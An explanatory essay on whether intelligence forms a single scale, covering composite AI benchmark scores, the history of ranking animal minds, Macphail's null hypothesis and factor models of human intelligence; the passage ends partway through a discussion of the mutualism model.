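# Whether Intelligence Is a Single Scale, and Whether Advanced Minds Can Arise by Independent Paths

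## What it means for intelligence to have one scale or many forms

Intelligence has no agreed definition, but most definitions in use tie it to achieving goals. The philosophers Chilson and Schwitzgebel (2026) define it in *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence* as the capacity to use information to achieve goals in environments. They call an intelligence more general when it can achieve a wider range of goals in a wider range of environments. Their definition covers a crow using a stick to reach food, a student taking an exam and a computer program playing chess.

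People often speak as if minds sat on one line, with insects near the bottom, apes higher up, humans above the apes, and machines on course to pass them all. In *My Childhood Role Model*, an essay on the site Read the Sequences, Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on the risks of artificial intelligence (AI), places a mouse, a chimpanzee, a "village idiot" and Einstein near the left end of the line and leaves a long stretch to their right for minds that do not exist yet. The blogger Tim Urban uses a staircase instead. In a passage that appears in Mike Industries' *The Artificial Intelligence Revolution* (2016), a machine on the second-highest step is to humans as humans are to ants.

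Both drawings are based on the single-scale view, the claim that all minds can be ranked, at least roughly, from less to more intelligent. Chilson and Schwitzgebel, who reject this view, call it the linear model. They point out that it concerns order, not speed. Even forecasts of an exponential "intelligence explosion" depend on it, since a curve of intelligence against time needs a single quantity on the vertical axis.

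### Four claims in one picture

The picture of the line combines four claims:

- Ranking: it is possible to put all minds in order from less to more intelligent.
- Correlation: within a population, individuals who do well at one mental task tend to do well at others.
- Single mechanism: one underlying cause explains why abilities go together.
- Single route: advanced cognition comes about in only one way, so any mind that has it arrived through much the same stages.

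Evidence for one of these claims may be no evidence for another, though the claims are easy to confuse. If every member of one species outperformed every member of a second at every task, and every member of the second did the same against a third, the three species would form a clear ranking. Within each species, though, the individuals with the best memory for places might be no better than average at judging quantities, so species can be ranked even when these abilities are uncorrelated among their members.

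Abilities can also correlate within a species without putting all minds on a single scale. People who score well on one mental test tend to score well on others. Psychologists call this pattern the positive manifold and summarise it with a statistical dimension called the general factor. It describes how people differ from one another, so it can't be used to place an octopus or a chess program on the same scale. Chilson and Schwitzgebel make this point about IQ tests, on which language models can outscore the average person. They argue that skill at such puzzles correlates, at best, with some wider capacity in humans, and that we can't assume the same link holds in a machine.

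Correlation also doesn't require a single mechanism. Good food and good schooling might each improve several abilities at once, and a large vocabulary might make reading easier, which enlarges the vocabulary further. Scores would then rise and fall together with no single capacity behind them. Conversely, if a batch of robots did all their thinking on identical processors, one mechanism would serve every task but produce no correlation among their scores, because it would not vary from robot to robot.

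Chilson and Schwitzgebel compare the single-scale view to a mountain, where everyone who reaches the summit passes the three-quarter mark, but hikers take different paths. They deny, however, that intelligence has a well-defined summit. The crow family may be an animal example of different paths to similar abilities. *Natural, Artificial, and Human Intelligences* (Pothos and Widdows, 2025) describes the family's problem-solving as comparable to that of chimpanzees, although birds and apes have very differently organised brains. The same process can also produce different forms of intelligence. If engineers run the same learning procedure on chess games in one machine and on recorded speech in another, they get two systems, neither of which can do the other's task.

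### Profiles, dominance and composite scores

Ranking minds takes more than testing them. Tests give an ability profile, the full list of how well a mind does at each kind of task, before anyone adds anything up. Suppose that three minds take three tests:

| Mind | Test 1 | Test 2 | Test 3 | Average, equal weights | Average, test 2 counted double |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 9 | 3 | 5 | 5.67 | 5.00 |
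| B | 5 | 7 | 4 | 5.33 | 5.75 |
| C | 4 | 2 | 3 | 3.00 | 2.75 |

One mind dominates another if it does at least as well on every task considered and better on at least one. The dominant mind then ranks higher however the tasks are weighted, as long as every weight is positive. For example, if minds A and B both outscore mind C on every test, C will have a lower weighted average than either of them.

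Neither A nor B dominates, since A scores higher on tests 1 and 3 and B scores higher on test 2. To rank them, someone has to weight the results and combine them into a single number, called a composite score. With equal weights, A scores (9 + 3 + 5)/3 = 5.67 and B scores (5 + 7 + 4)/3 = 5.33, so A leads. If test 2 counts double, A scores (9 + 6 + 5)/4 = 5.0 and B scores (5 + 14 + 4)/4 = 5.75, so B leads. The ranking reverses, without any change in either mind, once test 2 counts for more than 1.25 times as much as each of the other tests.

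In the decathlon, which of two performances ranks higher can depend on the scoring tables. In June 1984 the West German decathlete Jürgen Hingsen scored 8,798 points, and two months later Daley Thompson of Great Britain scored 8,797. Revised scoring tables give Hingsen 8,832 points and Thompson 8,847 for the same performances, which puts Thompson ahead.

The method of combining scores matters as much as the weights. *A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) scores AI models on ten abilities, each worth a tenth of the total. It defines AGI, or artificial general intelligence, as a machine that matches the versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult. OpenAI's GPT-5 (2025) scored 57%, with full marks for mathematics and zero for storing new long-term memories. *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI* (Fourati, 2025) objects that a plain average allows great strength in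 one ability to offset a complete gap in another. Fourati recalculated the GPT-5 result as a geometric mean, which multiplies the scores and takes a root instead of adding and dividing, so low scores pull the result down sharply. In this version, the plain average was 58% and the geometric mean was 16%. Because a true zero would make the whole geometric mean zero, Fourati replaces it with a tiny positive number, and a smaller one would give a result below 16%. Switching to the geometric mean also reverses the order of A and B, which score 5.13 and 5.19 with the weights still equal.

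Sometimes nobody chooses the weights. On LMArena, a website where visitors compare the answers of two AI models and vote for the better one, a topic's weight depends on how often visitors ask about it. Jung, Lee and colleagues (2026) analysed 135,634 of these votes on 53 models in *Who Defines "Best"?*. Programming and software made up about 30% of the questions, and the models' ranking changed with the kind of question.

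Ranking models by a majority vote across measures avoids the need to choose weights, but it can fail to produce a ranking. In *Beyond Arrow*, Gordienko, Jansen and colleagues (2026) give an example that compares three older language models on formal logic questions by accuracy, speed and brevity. GPT-4 beat Qwen1.5 on two of the three measures, Qwen1.5 beat GPT-3.5 on two, and GPT-3.5 beat GPT-4 on two, so the results formed a circle. Speed and brevity are hardly mental abilities in the usual sense, but the same circle could arise with any three tests. Gordienko and colleagues found circles in 51 of the 57 subjects they searched. They also prove that circles cannot occur when the rankings have certain kinds of shared structure. For 1,426 of the 3,486 combinations of models and measures they checked, one such structure was present in every subject.

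Chilson and Schwitzgebel conclude that any composite score for general intelligence is arbitrary, because for every model that yields a precise number, another model about as plausible yields a very different one. How much this weakens the single-scale view depends on which minds exist. If most pairs of minds resemble A and C, almost any sensible weights will give the same order, and the single-scale view requires only a rough ranking. If most pairs resemble A and B, the order depends entirely on the weights chosen.

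The choice of tests matters too. Adding a fourth test on which C beats A would end A's dominance over C, but no added test could make A dominate B. Pigeons have found their way home over more than 100 kilometres, which few people could do unaided. Pothos and Widdows reply that nobody would call an individual pigeon intelligent for this, just as nobody would call an individual human intelligent for learning to walk, because evolution has given nearly every member of the species the skill. Leaving homing off the list of tests for that reason means deciding what intelligence is before any scoring begins.

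### Scales that order and scales with equal units

Averaging test scores treats the step from 3 to 4 as equal to the step from 8 to 9, which not every scale supports. The Mohs scale only ranks minerals by hardness, from 1 for the softest to 10 for the hardest, so the gap between 3 and 4 need not match the gap between 8 and 9. Degrees Celsius are equal steps, but their zero is arbitrary, so an object at 60 degrees is not twice as hot as one at 30. The Kelvin scale has equal steps and a true zero, so "twice as much" makes sense there. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Measurement in Science*, these types of scale differ in how far one can change the numbers without losing information. On a scale that only gives an order, one can change the numbers in any way that preserves the order.

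Suppose that test 2 in the example is like the Mohs scale, where only the order of the scores matters. Then an examiner may change B's 7 to a 9, because the order on that test is still B, A, C. But B's equal-weight average rises from 5.33 to 6.0, above A's 5.67. The change does not affect dominance, which depends only on the order within each test.

Comparing AI systems with people solves part of the problem by putting different faculties on a common scale. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, 2026), from Google DeepMind, proposes testing an AI system on ten faculties, from perception to social cognition, and recording the percentage of a human sample that the system outperforms on each. But percentiles are still ranks, and moving from the 50th to the 60th may take far less improvement than moving from the 89th to the 99th.

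Comparing distances on a scale of intelligence also requires equal units. Slate Star Codex's *Where The Falling Einstein Meets The Rising Mouse* (2017) describes an argument that the gap between mice and chimpanzees is immense and the gap between an average person and Einstein trivial by comparison, so an AI might take ten years to get from mouse to chimpanzee but one day to get from the average person to Einstein. AI Impacts' *The range of human intelligence* compares such distances without a formal unit. Without one, it is hard to tell how much "immense" and "trivial" describe the minds and how much they reflect the tasks people happened to think of.

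S. S. Stevens, the psychologist who devised this classification of scales, held that intelligence tests use ordering scales that try to approximate equal units (Open Measure, *Basic Empirical Operations*). Michell (2012), in *Alfred Binet and the Concept of Heterogeneous Orders*, suspects that intelligence has no such units. Some things have a genuine order even though the steps differ in kind. For example, one prison may be more secure than another because its walls are higher, and a third more secure still because its guards are better, but the two differences need not share a unit of security. Alfred Binet, co-author of the first intelligence scale, said his scale produced "a hierarchy among diverse intelligences". If he was right, tests can rank people by intelligence but cannot measure it, however good they become. Michell also cites the philosopher Curt Ducasse's contrary opinion that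 nobody ever knows a thing to be unmeasurable by nature.

### Inherited likeness and separate origins

Two species may share an ability or other trait because both inherited it from a common ancestor, which is called homology. If their common ancestor lacked the trait and similar versions evolved separately in each lineage, the process is called convergent evolution.

Wings show both homology and convergence. Bird and bat wings contain the same series of bones, one in the upper limb, two in the lower, then wrist and digits, because both animals descend from a four-limbed ancestor with that arrangement. The two are therefore homologous as forelimbs, but because that ancestor could not fly, they are convergent as wings. A bat's wing is skin stretched between very long fingers, while a bird's has shrunken fingers and a surface of feathers. An insect's wing has none of these bones.

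Humans and octopuses both have camera-type eyes, in which a lens focuses an image onto a light-sensitive retina. Their last common ancestor lived more than 500 million years ago and had, at most, much simpler organs for sensing light. The eyes' wiring still reflects their separate origins. Human nerve fibres run across the front of the retina and leave through a gap, which causes a blind spot, while octopus nerve fibres leave from behind and cause none. Yet both eyes catch light with proteins from a family older than either lineage. Whether the eye evolved once or more than once therefore depends on whether one means the organ or its ingredients. Any claim that intelligence evolved twice is ambiguous in the same way, because two lineages may have inherited nerve cells from a common ancestor but separately evolved the circuits that plan and remember.

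Two lineages could evolve advanced cognition separately and still pass through the same stages in the same order, so separate origins don't prove different routes. To show that advanced cognition has arisen more than once, a biologist needs a family tree and a good idea of what the common ancestor could do. Testing the claim that there is only one route also requires comparing the steps each lineage took and the architecture it ended with, meaning the parts of the mind and how they are connected.

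### What cleverness says about wants

Architecture matters for predicting a mind's behavior, because two minds that succeed at the same tasks by different means are likely to fail at different ones. Chilson and Schwitzgebel draw this lesson from the separate evolution of flight and apply it to image-recognition programs, which label most pictures as people do but mislabel pictures with alterations too slight for people to see.

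An observer wants to foresee more than failures. Burnell and colleagues separate what a system can do from what it tends to do, such as how readily it takes risks and how well it is aligned with human values, and they would measure these tendencies separately from the ten faculties. The profile (9, 3, 5) has no entry for A's goals, so two minds could share it and have opposite goals. The philosopher Nick Bostrom generalises this point in his orthogonality thesis, which holds that almost any level of intelligence can in principle go with almost any final goal, meaning something an agent pursues for its own sake.

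Knowing how capable a mind is still helps somewhat in predicting what it will do. A forecaster can rule out plans the mind couldn't carry out and can predict the outcome once the goal is known. A spectator, for example, expects a grandmaster to beat a beginner without being able to name the moves. To infer the goal itself, people mostly rely on the mind's similarity to their own. Chilson and Schwitzgebel observe that even an octopus's goals are hard for humans to understand because its existence is so different, though it is still an animal that must find food and mate. An AI system lacks that common ground, so they expect people to misread it more easily.

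The number of routes to advanced cognition matters for motives as well as abilities. If there is only one, all minds that take it may end up wanting similar things, and humans would be a fair guide to the others. If there are several, an observer could know that a mind is very likely to get what it wants but have little idea what it wants.

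## The ladder of animals, from antiquity to the 1980s

People ranked animals on a single scale long before anyone tested animal intelligence. In the fourth century BC Aristotle, in *The History of Animals*, described an "upward scale" from lifeless things through plants to animals. He thought the steps were too small for anyone to say where one kind ends and the next begins. One of his borderline cases is the pinna, a shellfish that lives rooted to one spot like a plant.

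This scale ranks things by how alive they seem. Aristotle's remarks on minds are closer to a profile of separate abilities than to a single score. He wrote that some mental qualities differ between humans and animals only in amount, and that a human may have more of one and an animal more of another. Other human qualities, such as wisdom, have only a rough counterpart in animals.

Later writers were less careful. Aristotle's biology reached medieval Europe through Michael Scot's Latin translation of an Arabic edition, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Aristotle's Biology*. Christian thinkers extended the scale upward, with angels above humans and God at the top, and treated a higher place as a worthier one. In this *scala naturae*, or ladder of nature, every kind of thing had a permanent place. In the early nineteenth century, the French naturalist Jean-Baptiste Lamarck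 added the idea of progress. He held that nervous systems grow more perfect from level to level, and that new mental capacities appear as they do.

Charles Darwin's theory of evolution described a branching tree, but the ladder survived under a more scientific name, the phylogenetic scale, on which fish, reptiles, birds and mammals were successive stages on the way to humans. Darwin's younger friend George Romanes set out to find what his *Animal Intelligence* (1882) called each group's "grade of psychological development", and then to relate the results to evolution. The psychologist Macphail (1987), in *The comparative psychology of intelligence*, describes a common belief of the time that living animals display some of the stages through which the human intellect had passed. As late as 1958 the American psychologist Harry Harlow expected animals' success at learning tasks to roughly match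 their positions on the phylogenetic scale.

The scale thus combined a ranking of minds with a single route to advanced cognition. Its users assumed that animals had appeared in history in the same order as the rungs.

### Fishlike and ratlike learning

Around 1900 Edward Thorndike studied the question in the laboratory by giving similar tasks to fish, chickens, cats, dogs and monkeys. Monkeys learned more than cats, and faster, but learning followed much the same course in all the species. Thorndike suggested that the underlying process might be the same in every animal. According to Bitterman's *The Comparative Analysis of Learning* (1975), most psychologists came to agree, so they saw little reason to study many species and settled on a few convenient ones.

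M. E. Bitterman thought Thorndike's conclusion deserved a proper test. He used two tasks to see whether the same change in conditions affected different species in the same way. Counting errors could not show whether species learned differently, because a slow learner and a fast one may learn in the same way.

In serial reversal learning, an animal chooses between two options, only one of which brings food. Each time the animal learns which one, the experimenter swaps them. Rats got quicker at switching as the reversals went on, but Bitterman's goldfish did not.

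In probability-learning experiments, one option is rewarded more often than the other, say on 70% of trials against 30%. Rats tended to settle on the better option, while fish divided their choices in about the same proportion as the rewards. An animal that always picks the better option gets food on 70% of trials, but one that matches the odds gets it on only 0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3 = 58%.

Each task came in a spatial version, where the options differed in position, and a visual version, where they differed in appearance. The animals fell into this pattern:

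| Animal | Spatial reversal | Visual reversal | Spatial probability | Visual probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Monkey | Ratlike | Ratlike | Ratlike | Ratlike |
| Rat | Ratlike | Ratlike | Ratlike | Ratlike |
| Pigeon | Ratlike | Ratlike | Ratlike | Fishlike |
| Turtle | Ratlike | Fishlike | Ratlike | Fishlike |
| Goldfish | Fishlike | Fishlike | Fishlike | Fishlike |

If ratlike learning counts as better, rats dominate pigeons, pigeons dominate turtles and turtles dominate goldfish, so the four animals form a ladder whose order no choice of weights could change. In *The Evolution of Intelligence*, Bitterman (1965) interpreted the differences as differences in kind. In another article that year, he wrote of new modes of learning appearing "as we ascend the phyletic scale".

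### A tree has no rungs

In 1969 two American researchers, William Hodos and C. B. G. Campbell, criticized that phrase and argued that no such scale exists. Living species sit at the tips of a branching tree, and no tip is higher than another. Goldfish are not the ancestors of rats, nor are rats the ancestors of monkeys. The goldfish lineage has kept evolving since it split from the lineage that led to mammals, so both have had the same time to change.

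Arranging the three in order therefore doesn't reveal an evolutionary sequence. If goldfish fail a test that rats pass, the rat's ancestors may have gained an ability after the split, or the goldfish's ancestors may have lost one. The two test results can't show which happened. To reconstruct the history, a researcher needs species whose family tree provides some evidence of what their common ancestor was like, and close relatives are usually best for this. Dewey (2007), in an online psychology textbook, adds that the scale encourages people to imagine that a slightly cleverer rat would think like a cat.

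Macphail accepted this criticism but still defended the experiments. If rats and goldfish learn simple associations in the same way but only rats improve with repeated reversals, he argued, then rats must have some further mechanism, and psychologists have learned something about rats whatever the fish's ancestry. Bitterman replied more sharply that Hodos and Campbell should have asked why comparative psychology had so few comparisons, not why it had no theory. He thought comparisons were few because the field already had a dominant theory, Thorndike's, which denied that learning had changed in any fundamental way.

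The evolutionary tree is a strong objection to reading the ladder as a line of descent, but a much weaker objection to ranking animals by intelligence, because monkeys could outdo goldfish at every task on a list even though neither descends from the other.

Some psychologists therefore tried to keep the ladder without basing it on ancestry. Greenberg (1995), in *Anagenetic Theory in Comparative Psychology*, defends sorting animals into grades, or levels of advance, regardless of their evolutionary branch. "Anagenesis" means evolutionary change that counts as progress. Greenberg equates progress with growing complexity and cites a proposal by the biologists Peter Saunders and Mae-Wan Ho to measure complexity by the number of different types of component an organism has.

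For behavior, Greenberg turns to the psychologist T. C. Schneirla, who ranked animals by how flexibly they behave. A later version of Schneirla's scheme has five levels, with all primates at the highest. Greenberg would divide that level in three, with most primates at the bottom, apes that have learned some language above them, and humans at the top.

Greenberg admits that the criteria for grades are partly subjective. His own revision, for example, ranks primates by language, at which humans are bound to come first. He also points out that comparisons between distant species can be useful, and repeats a remark that testing thalidomide on sea urchin eggs instead of adult mammals would have kept the drug off the market. That example supports studying distant species but not ranking them on a ladder, since the "lower" animal would have been the better guide to the danger for humans.

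Saunders and Ho claimed only a "partial ordering" of species, meaning that some pairs may have no order. According to Macphail, a stronger claim would require every lineage to have added the same mental devices in the same sequence, each depending on those before it. A fish could then show a stage that the ancestors of mammals had passed through. But if two species reached their abilities by different paths, he saw little value in assigning them to different grades, even when one could solve more problems than the other.

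### Levels of learning and the size of brains

A ladder of tasks avoids some of this trouble. Gregory Razran had listed eleven levels of learning, from habituation (growing used to a repeated stimulus) to thinking. In 1980 the psychologist Roger Thomas proposed eight. The lowest is habituation, followed by two simple kinds of conditioning, then chains of responses, then learning several discriminations at once. The top three levels require concepts, first of classes of things, then of relations such as "and", "or" and "if", and finally of "if and only if".

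Thomas cared less about how fast a species learned than about whether it could succeed at all under suitable conditions. This makes comparisons fairer, because a clumsy or half-hungry animal may be slow at a task it can do. But the levels rank minds only if an animal that reaches one level has also mastered those below it. Species with the same highest level also tie, however much they differ in other ways.

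Harry Jerison measured brains instead. Large animals tend to have large brains, and an elephant's outweighs a human's about three times over, so he compared each brain with the one expected for a mammal of that size. With both masses in grams, his encephalization quotient is:

quotient = brain mass ÷ (0.12 × body mass^(2/3))

The power 2/3 is the rate at which the surface of a body grows with its mass if its shape stays the same. The 0.12 puts a typical mammal at about 1. Round figures of a realistic size for a capuchin monkey and a gorilla give:

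| Animal | Brain | Body | Expected brain | Quotient |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capuchin | 70 g | 3,000 g | 25 g | 2.8 |
| Gorilla | 500 g | 120,000 g | 292 g | 1.7 |

Gorillas rank well above capuchins by brain size but well below them by encephalization quotient. A gorilla's brain is seven times as large as a capuchin's, but it would have to weigh about 820 grams for the gorilla to match the capuchin's quotient.

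Greenberg presents the quotient as an objective measure. It is objective in the sense that anyone with scales will get the same result, but it may not measure intelligence. If the gorilla's weight fell to 100 kilograms, its quotient would rise from 1.7 to 1.9 with no change in its brain. A ladder built on brain size therefore needs some independent evidence of what the animals can do, and getting it means returning to behavioral tests and their problems.

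### Macphail's null hypothesis

One such problem appeared in work on "learning sets", where an animal solves a long series of problems, each with a new pair of objects, and choosing the right object earns food. Zentall (2021) describes this work in *Macphail (1987) Revisited*. Monkeys began by getting about 65% right on the second trial of each problem, and after some 60 problems they got about 98%. They had learned to repeat a choice that earned food and to switch after one that didn't. Rats reached only about 75% after 78 problems, which fitted the ladder. Then other experimenters replaced the objects with smells, and the rats improved at a rate comparable to the monkeys'.

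Macphail came to think that most of the evidence for differences in animal intelligence might also prove unsound. In a 1982 book, he surveyed the experiments and concluded that nobody had yet demonstrated any difference in intelligence among non-human vertebrates. He therefore proposed the null hypothesis that there is no difference, either qualitative or quantitative, which researchers should assume until someone demonstrates one. A difference is qualitative if one species has a mental mechanism that another lacks, and quantitative if both have it but one uses it more efficiently. He set humans apart, on something like a higher rung, because he thought only they have an inborn device for acquiring language.

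His argument rests on what Bitterman called contextual variables, features of a test that affect performance but aren't part of intelligence. An animal may fail because it can't see the stimuli well, because it has wings instead of hands, or because the reward doesn't tempt it. Experimenters can't make a fish and a rat equally hungry, since there is no common measure of their hunger. Bitterman's remedy, which few researchers took the trouble to apply, was to vary each condition widely. If fish fail at every level of hunger and rats succeed at most of them, hunger probably doesn't explain the difference.

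Macphail's best case was Bitterman's work with goldfish. When rats that have been running for 256 food pellets start getting only 16, they become slower than rats that have always received 16, as though disappointed. Goldfish whose reward fell from 40 worms to four kept swimming as fast as before. Bitterman concluded that rats form expectations and fish do not, because fish link a stimulus only to a response and never to another stimulus.

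His own later experiment undermined this. Goldfish first saw lines on coloured backgrounds, for example a horizontal line on red and a vertical one on green. They then learned which line, shown alone, brought food. When they went on to choose between the colours, they learned faster if the rewarded colour was the one that had appeared with the rewarded line, so they had evidently linked the colours and lines to each other. Rats, meanwhile, don't always act as though disappointed. In several studies, rats that were switched from a strong to a weak sugar solution ran no more slowly than rats that had always had the weak one. They fell below the other group only when experimenters measured drinking or lever presses instead. Bitterman also withdrew his claim that goldfish never improve at reversals, which removes part of the bottom row of the table above.

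Macphail's critics had an argument from ecology, made by the psychologist Robert Lockard in 1971, that what people call intelligence is a collection of special abilities, each shaped by the problems of one way of life. Macphail replied that many species learn arbitrary laboratory tasks unlike anything in their natural lives, which would be odd if they had only specialised abilities. If a songbird and a non-songbird did equally well on all such tasks, he would call them equally intelligent, even though only the songbird can learn songs. Pothos and Widdows set aside the pigeon's homing ability on similar grounds. In both cases the conclusion depends largely on which abilities the scorer excludes.

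### The hypothesis after 1987

Macphail's 1987 article appeared with mostly hostile replies from other researchers. Patricia Goldman-Rakic and Todd Preuss called the hypothesis "merely the epitaph on the head stone of comparative cognition". Another reply was that without an agreed definition of intelligence, nobody can say whether quantitative differences exist. Colombo and Scarf (2020) consider this objection fair in *Are There Differences in “Intelligence” Between Nonhuman Species?*, though it counts equally against anyone who thinks such differences do exist.

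The fullest case against Macphail draws on studies of birds. Bastos and Taylor (2020), in *Macphail's Null Hypothesis of Vertebrate Intelligence*, reason that if contextual variables caused the differences in species' test results, distant relatives should differ most, because a test that suits one is least likely to suit the other. Yet apes, parrots and the crow family, whose brains have very different layouts, succeed at several tasks that closer relatives of each fail. In one task, an experimenter hides food in a container, moves the container behind some screens and then shows that the container is empty. Apes, parrots and crows work out where the food must be, while lemurs and ring doves do not.

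A defender of Macphail could reply that apes, crows and parrots all have sharp eyes and like handling things, so they may just be suited to tests that humans design. But lemurs can follow food when they see it being moved behind screens, so they evidently see the equipment and want the reward. They fail only when the movement is hidden, which is much better evidence of a difference in intelligence than a failure alone would be.

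This doesn't support the old ladder either, since lemurs are primates and the phylogenetic scale places them well above any parrot. Other differences don form a ladder at all. Crow species that store food remember places better than species that don't, but the two groups remember colours about equally well. They seem to differ in their profiles of ability, in a way tied to how the birds live.

Colombo and Scarf's view is closer to Macphail's. They reviewed tests of whether animals grasp the idea of "the same". In these tests, an animal sees a sample and must pick the matching item from two choices. Monkeys trained on only two items can apply the rule to new ones. Pigeons at first seemed unable to do this. Then experimenters made them peck the sample 20 times before the choices appeared, and trained them on three items instead of two. The third item raised the number of possible displays from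 four to 12, too many to memorise easily. With these changes, the pigeons did as well with new items as the monkeys had.

Colombo and Scarf conclude that species have the same kinds of ability and differ mainly in how carefully an experimenter must arrange the conditions. But if general intelligence includes coping with a wide range of environments, as Chilson and Schwitzgebel hold, an animal that grasps sameness only under special conditions is less intelligent in that respect, and the test should also measure how much its performance depends on those conditions.

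Zentall, who has studied pigeons for most of his career, thinks Macphail's idea has "a lot to be said for it". He finds that pigeons make some of the same mistakes as people. They prefer a one-in-five chance of ten food pellets, which yields two on average, to a guaranteed three. After pecking one key ten times, they will go back to it and make the 20 more pecks it requires, even though ten pecks at another key would earn the same food. Shared errors like these suggest shared mechanisms, but they don't show that pigeons equal other animals in ability, and Zentall did not set out to compare species.

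Bastos, Taylor and Zentall all wrote for a collection of papers on Macphail that also covered eels, marine mammals and spiders. Its editors, Colombo, Scarf and Zentall (2021), report in *The Comparative Psychology of Intelligence* that nearly all the contributors agreed with Macphail that there are no qualitative differences, but most thought there are quantitative ones. The first conclusion may be premature. Bastos and Taylor say that researchers have hardly tested for qualitative differences between animal species because they have focused on what is unique to humans.

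It is also unclear whether any test could refute Macphail's hypothesis. He saw that the list of possible contextual variables has no end, and Zentall doubts that anyone could show the hypothesis to be false, because nobody can be sure the conditions were right for the species. That is strictly correct, but a long run of failures under good conditions can still make the hypothesis implausible.

Bastos and Taylor suggest ways to learn more from an animal's failure on a test. One is to start with an easier task that uses the same equipment. New Caledonian crows did badly on a self-control test that required them to watch a human hand move food, but they matched the great apes after some training in following hands. Another is to use Bayesian statistics, which can distinguish evidence that an animal lacks an ability from a shortage of data. This helps establish that the animals failed, but not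 why.

Their most promising suggestion is to look at the kind of mistake an animal makes. Suppose one jar holds 20 winning tokens and ten losing ones, and a second holds four of each. A token drawn unseen from the first jar wins two times in three, and one from the second wins half the time. Great apes and kea, which are New Zealand parrots, compare the proportions in such problems. Capuchins seem to avoid whichever jar has more losing tokens, which would lead them to the second jar. A bored or short-sighted monkey would choose more or less at random, but one following this rule would reliably pick the worse jar.

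## The general factor in people and other animals, from 1904 to the present

In 1904 the English psychologist Charles Spearman reported that children who did well in one school subject tended to do well in the others. *High-performing teams* gives the example of a student with high grades in botany, who would probably also have high grades in mathematics, music and languages. Spearman thought that people have different amounts of one general ability, which he likened to mental energy, and that every test draws on it to some degree. The general factor, or g, is the statistical version of this idea.

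Psychologists have found the positive manifold that he noticed in nearly every population and set of tests they have tried. They still disagree about whether he explained it correctly.

### How one factor reproduces a table of correlations

In Spearman's model, each test score has two parts:

score = loading × g + a part specific to that test

Test scores and g are both scaled to have an average of zero and a standard deviation (the usual measure of spread) of one. A test's loading is then its correlation with g, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one. If the specific parts are uncorrelated with g and with each other, the correlation between two tests is the product of their loadings, because g is all they have in common.

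Suppose that vocabulary has a loading of 0.8, arithmetic 0.7 and puzzles 0.6. Vocabulary and arithmetic should correlate at 0.8 × 0.7 = 0.56, vocabulary and puzzles at 0.48, and arithmetic and puzzles at 0.42. Adding a memory test with a loading of 0.5 gives this table:

| | Vocabulary | Arithmetic | Puzzles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic | 0.56 | | |
| Puzzles | 0.48 | 0.42 | |
| Memory | 0.40 | 0.35 | 0.30 |

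Nobody can observe g directly, so psychologists use factor analysis to infer each test's loading on g from the correlations between tests. For example, multiplying vocabulary's correlations with the other two tests and dividing by the correlation between those two gives 0.56 × 0.48 ÷ 0.42 = 0.64, and the square root of 0.64 is vocabulary's loading, 0.8. With only three tests, this is very weak evidence for a single factor, because three loadings can fit almost any three positive correlations. A fourth test makes it possible to check whether one factor is enough. If it is, then 0.56 × 0.30, 0.48 × 0.35 and 0.40 × 0.42 must all be equal, and here they all come to 0.168. If vocabulary and arithmetic shared something besides g, their correlation would be higher than 0.56 and the products would no longer match.

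Squaring a test's loading gives the share of the variation in that test that g accounts for. The four shares are 64%, 49%, 36% and 25%, or 43.5% on average. A principal component of the same table would account for about 57%, because it also absorbs some of the variation specific to each test. Many of the figures for animals below are for principal components, so they overstate g's share a little.

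In people, the first principal component usually accounts for 40 to 60% of the variation, according to Krakauer (2026), in *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, which applies the same method to AI models. Burkart, Schubiger and van Schaik (2017), in *The evolution of general intelligence*, put the typical figure at around 40%. The factor hardly depends on who wrote the tests. Krakauer cites a comparison of independently designed sets of tests, in which people's general scores from different sets correlated at more than 0.95.

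### Thurstone, Gardner and Carroll's three levels

The general factor, g, leaves half of the variation unexplained. The American psychologist Louis Thurstone objected in 1938 that a single number hides more informative abilities, such as skill with words, numbers or spatial relations. He was right that tests form clusters. For example, two vocabulary tests correlate more highly with each other than their loadings on g would predict. But the clusters also correlate with one another, so analyzing them yields a general factor again.

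John Carroll's 1993 survey of more than 460 datasets led to a compromise with three levels. Many narrow abilities are at the bottom, a few broad ones are in the middle, and the general factor is at the top. The broad abilities include fluid reasoning (the capacity to solve unfamiliar problems) and crystallised knowledge (the use of what one has already learned). Two people with the same general score can therefore have quite different ability profiles.

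Howard Gardner went further than Thurstone. In 1983 he proposed several separate intelligences, including musical, bodily and interpersonal intelligence. *The shared variance amongst the measures of individual differences and trait EI* (2026) describes the existence of g as now largely undisputed and the evidence for Gardner's theory as scant. Gardner's list also includes language, logic and spatial reasoning, and tests of these correlate positively with one another. Skill at dancing may well be more independent of them, but then the disagreement is over whether dancing counts as a mental ability, which correlations cannot settle.

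### A general factor without a general ability

Krakauer distinguishes psychometric g, a pattern in test scores, from psychological g, a single capacity that causes the pattern. Psychometric g can be compared to a cost-of-living index, which summarises the prices of food, rent and fuel but doesn't cause any of them to rise. At least three theories explain the pattern without a single cause.

Godfrey Thomson, another English psychologist, proposed the oldest in 1916. Suppose the mind contains a pool of 100 small elements that vary independently from person to person, and each test draws on a random 50 of them. Any two tests will then share about 25 elements. Their expected correlation is the number they share divided by the number each uses, 25/50 = 0.5. In general, if one test draws on a fraction p of the pool and another on a fraction q, the expected correlation is the square root of p ×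 q.

Thomson's model can reproduce the table above exactly. If vocabulary draws on 64% of the pool and arithmetic on 49%, they should correlate at √(0.64 × 0.49) = 0.56. Setting puzzles at 36% and memory at 25% gives the remaining correlations. The model also passes Spearman's check with the three products. The two models make the same predictions about the correlations, so no analysis of the correlations alone can show which is true.

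In 2006 the Dutch psychologist Han van der Maas and his colleagues proposed that abilities start out independent and help each other grow. They adapted an equation that ecologists use for species that benefit one another:

dxᵢ/dt = aᵢxᵢ(1 − xᵢ/Kᵢ) + aᵢ Σⱼ Mᵢⱼxⱼxᵢ/Kᵢ

Here xᵢ is a person's current level of ability i, and dxᵢ/dt is how fast it is growing. The growth-rate parameter is aᵢ, and Kᵢ is the level the ability would reach without help from other abilities, which depends on factors such as genes and schooling. Mᵢⱼ is how much ability j helps ability i. The first part of the equation describes growth that slows as the ability nears its limit, and the second part adds the help from all the other abilities.

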